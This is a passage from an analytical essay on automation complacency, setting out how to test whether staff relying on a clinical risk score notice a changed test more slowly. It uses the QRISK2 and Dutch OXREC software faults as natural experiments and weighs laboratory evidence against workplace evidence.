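| Had it for two years and has just lost it | 90 |

The score's presence would then account for 20 patients of delay (80 − 60), which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. Getting used to the score would account for another 70 (150 − 80), which they call the habituation effect. The last group's 30 extra patients of delay (90 − 60) would suggest that people had lost some skill or alertness and did not regain it as soon as the score was removed.

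The study's main weakness is that colleagues talk to each other. If each ward has 20 staff whose results are only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the required sample nearly doubles, from 216 people per group to about 420, or 21 wards. But if one nurse notices the change and tells everyone, the whole ward counts as a single observation, and the study needs 216 wards per group, which few hospital systems have. Staff on waiting wards may also hear about the new test from wards that already have the score.

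### Software faults as natural experiments

Some systems fail outside planned studies. In Britain, software used by many family doctors miscalculated QRISK2, a score for the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Geddes, an official responsible for primary care, wrote to doctors that the supplier had found the fault in April 2016 and that it may have affected scores since 2009. The regulator, MHRA (2016), reported that some patients' scores had been too high and others too low.

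Researchers could compare the treatment of patients with correct scores and similar patients with wrong ones, as others did with the faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County. Comparison groups exist because the fault occurred when the software filled in the calculator from a patient's record, but not when doctors typed in the data themselves or used the online version. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reports an official estimate that 35% of practices could have been affected, which leaves most practices unaffected.

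It is a weak test of detection, though. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* gives a figure of about 100 affected patients per practice, or little more than one a month over seven years. The score also predicts ten years ahead, so even the earliest patients' outcomes were incomplete when the supplier found the fault. Doctors who took the trouble to type in the data may also have been more careful in other ways.

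A similar fault affected Dutch probation staff, who use a score called OXREC when they advise courts on the risk that someone will reoffend. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), the Dutch justice inspectorate found three errors that had made the software's predictions incorrect since its introduction in 2018. It estimates that without the errors, about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different risk category, usually a higher one. Staff had little encouragement to object, having heard in an internal podcast that their own judgment without the score was no better than tossing a coin.

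The score went uncorrected for seven years, but this supports the concern less strongly than it might appear. The score was wrong from the first day, so staff had no earlier accurate scores to compare it with and no change to notice. The inspectorate also did not examine how far the wrong scores had influenced the staff's advice.

In both cases, the fault was inside the system, so people working without the system never encountered it. Researchers can use such faults to measure how much harm wrong scores do and whether heavy users correct fewer of them than light users. But even more data from such cases would not show whether unaided people would have noticed a comparable change sooner.

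### Results for and against the concern

The concern would gain strong support if aided people had a lower d′ than unaided people who met the same change, and took longer to notice it at an equal rate of false alarms. Support would be stronger if the gap widened when people were busy and when they had used the score for longer, and if aided people opened the laboratory results less often, which would link the delay to reduced checking. These results would also fit an older study, described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who worked manually.

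If aided people noticed failures as quickly as unaided people and raised fewer false alarms, that would count against the concern, because they would be better at judging whether anything had changed. Finding no difference in delay or false alarms would also count against it, if the study were large enough to rule out a gap that matters. If aided people took longer but raised fewer false alarms, and d′ was equal, the system would only have made them more cautious about reporting a change. That might be welcome where failures are rare, but harmful where missing even one would be very serious.

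The three measures of noticing could also give different results. If aided people realised as quickly as unaided people that the test had changed but kept following the score, the problem would lie in rules or habits, and training them to spot failures would not help. If outcome feedback eliminated the difference between the groups, managers could keep the score and focus on telling staff the outcomes sooner.

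### Laboratory hours and years of dependence

A defender of the concern can object that people in a five-hour experiment don't depend on a system the way a nurse does after using it for five years. Skills take months to fade, and participants know they are being studied. The breast-screening results support part of this objection, since radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers at work as in the laboratory. Experiments with frequent failures may therefore make people look better at noticing failures than they are.

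The gap between aided and unaided people need not grow with time, because experience could also teach people how a system fails. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), seeing an AI's predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, and by 9 points among those who had. This result does not suggest that familiarity makes people more vulnerable, but it is weak evidence because experience was not randomly assigned and clinicians counted as experienced after a single use.

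Trials in real workplaces have so far provided little of the missing evidence. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm.

A short experiment can still partly test the objection that dependence builds up with use. If it does, people who have had the score for 1,000 cases should already be somewhat slower to notice a changed test than people who have had it for 100. If they are not, anyone defending the objection has to explain why the effect begins only later. A null result would not exclude slow loss of skill, which researchers could study by following staff for years or by testing nurses from hospitals with and without a risk score on the simulated ward. The second option is quick and cheap, but hospitals that buy risk scores may differ from the others in staffing,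 training and patients, and any of these could affect how soon nurses notice the change.
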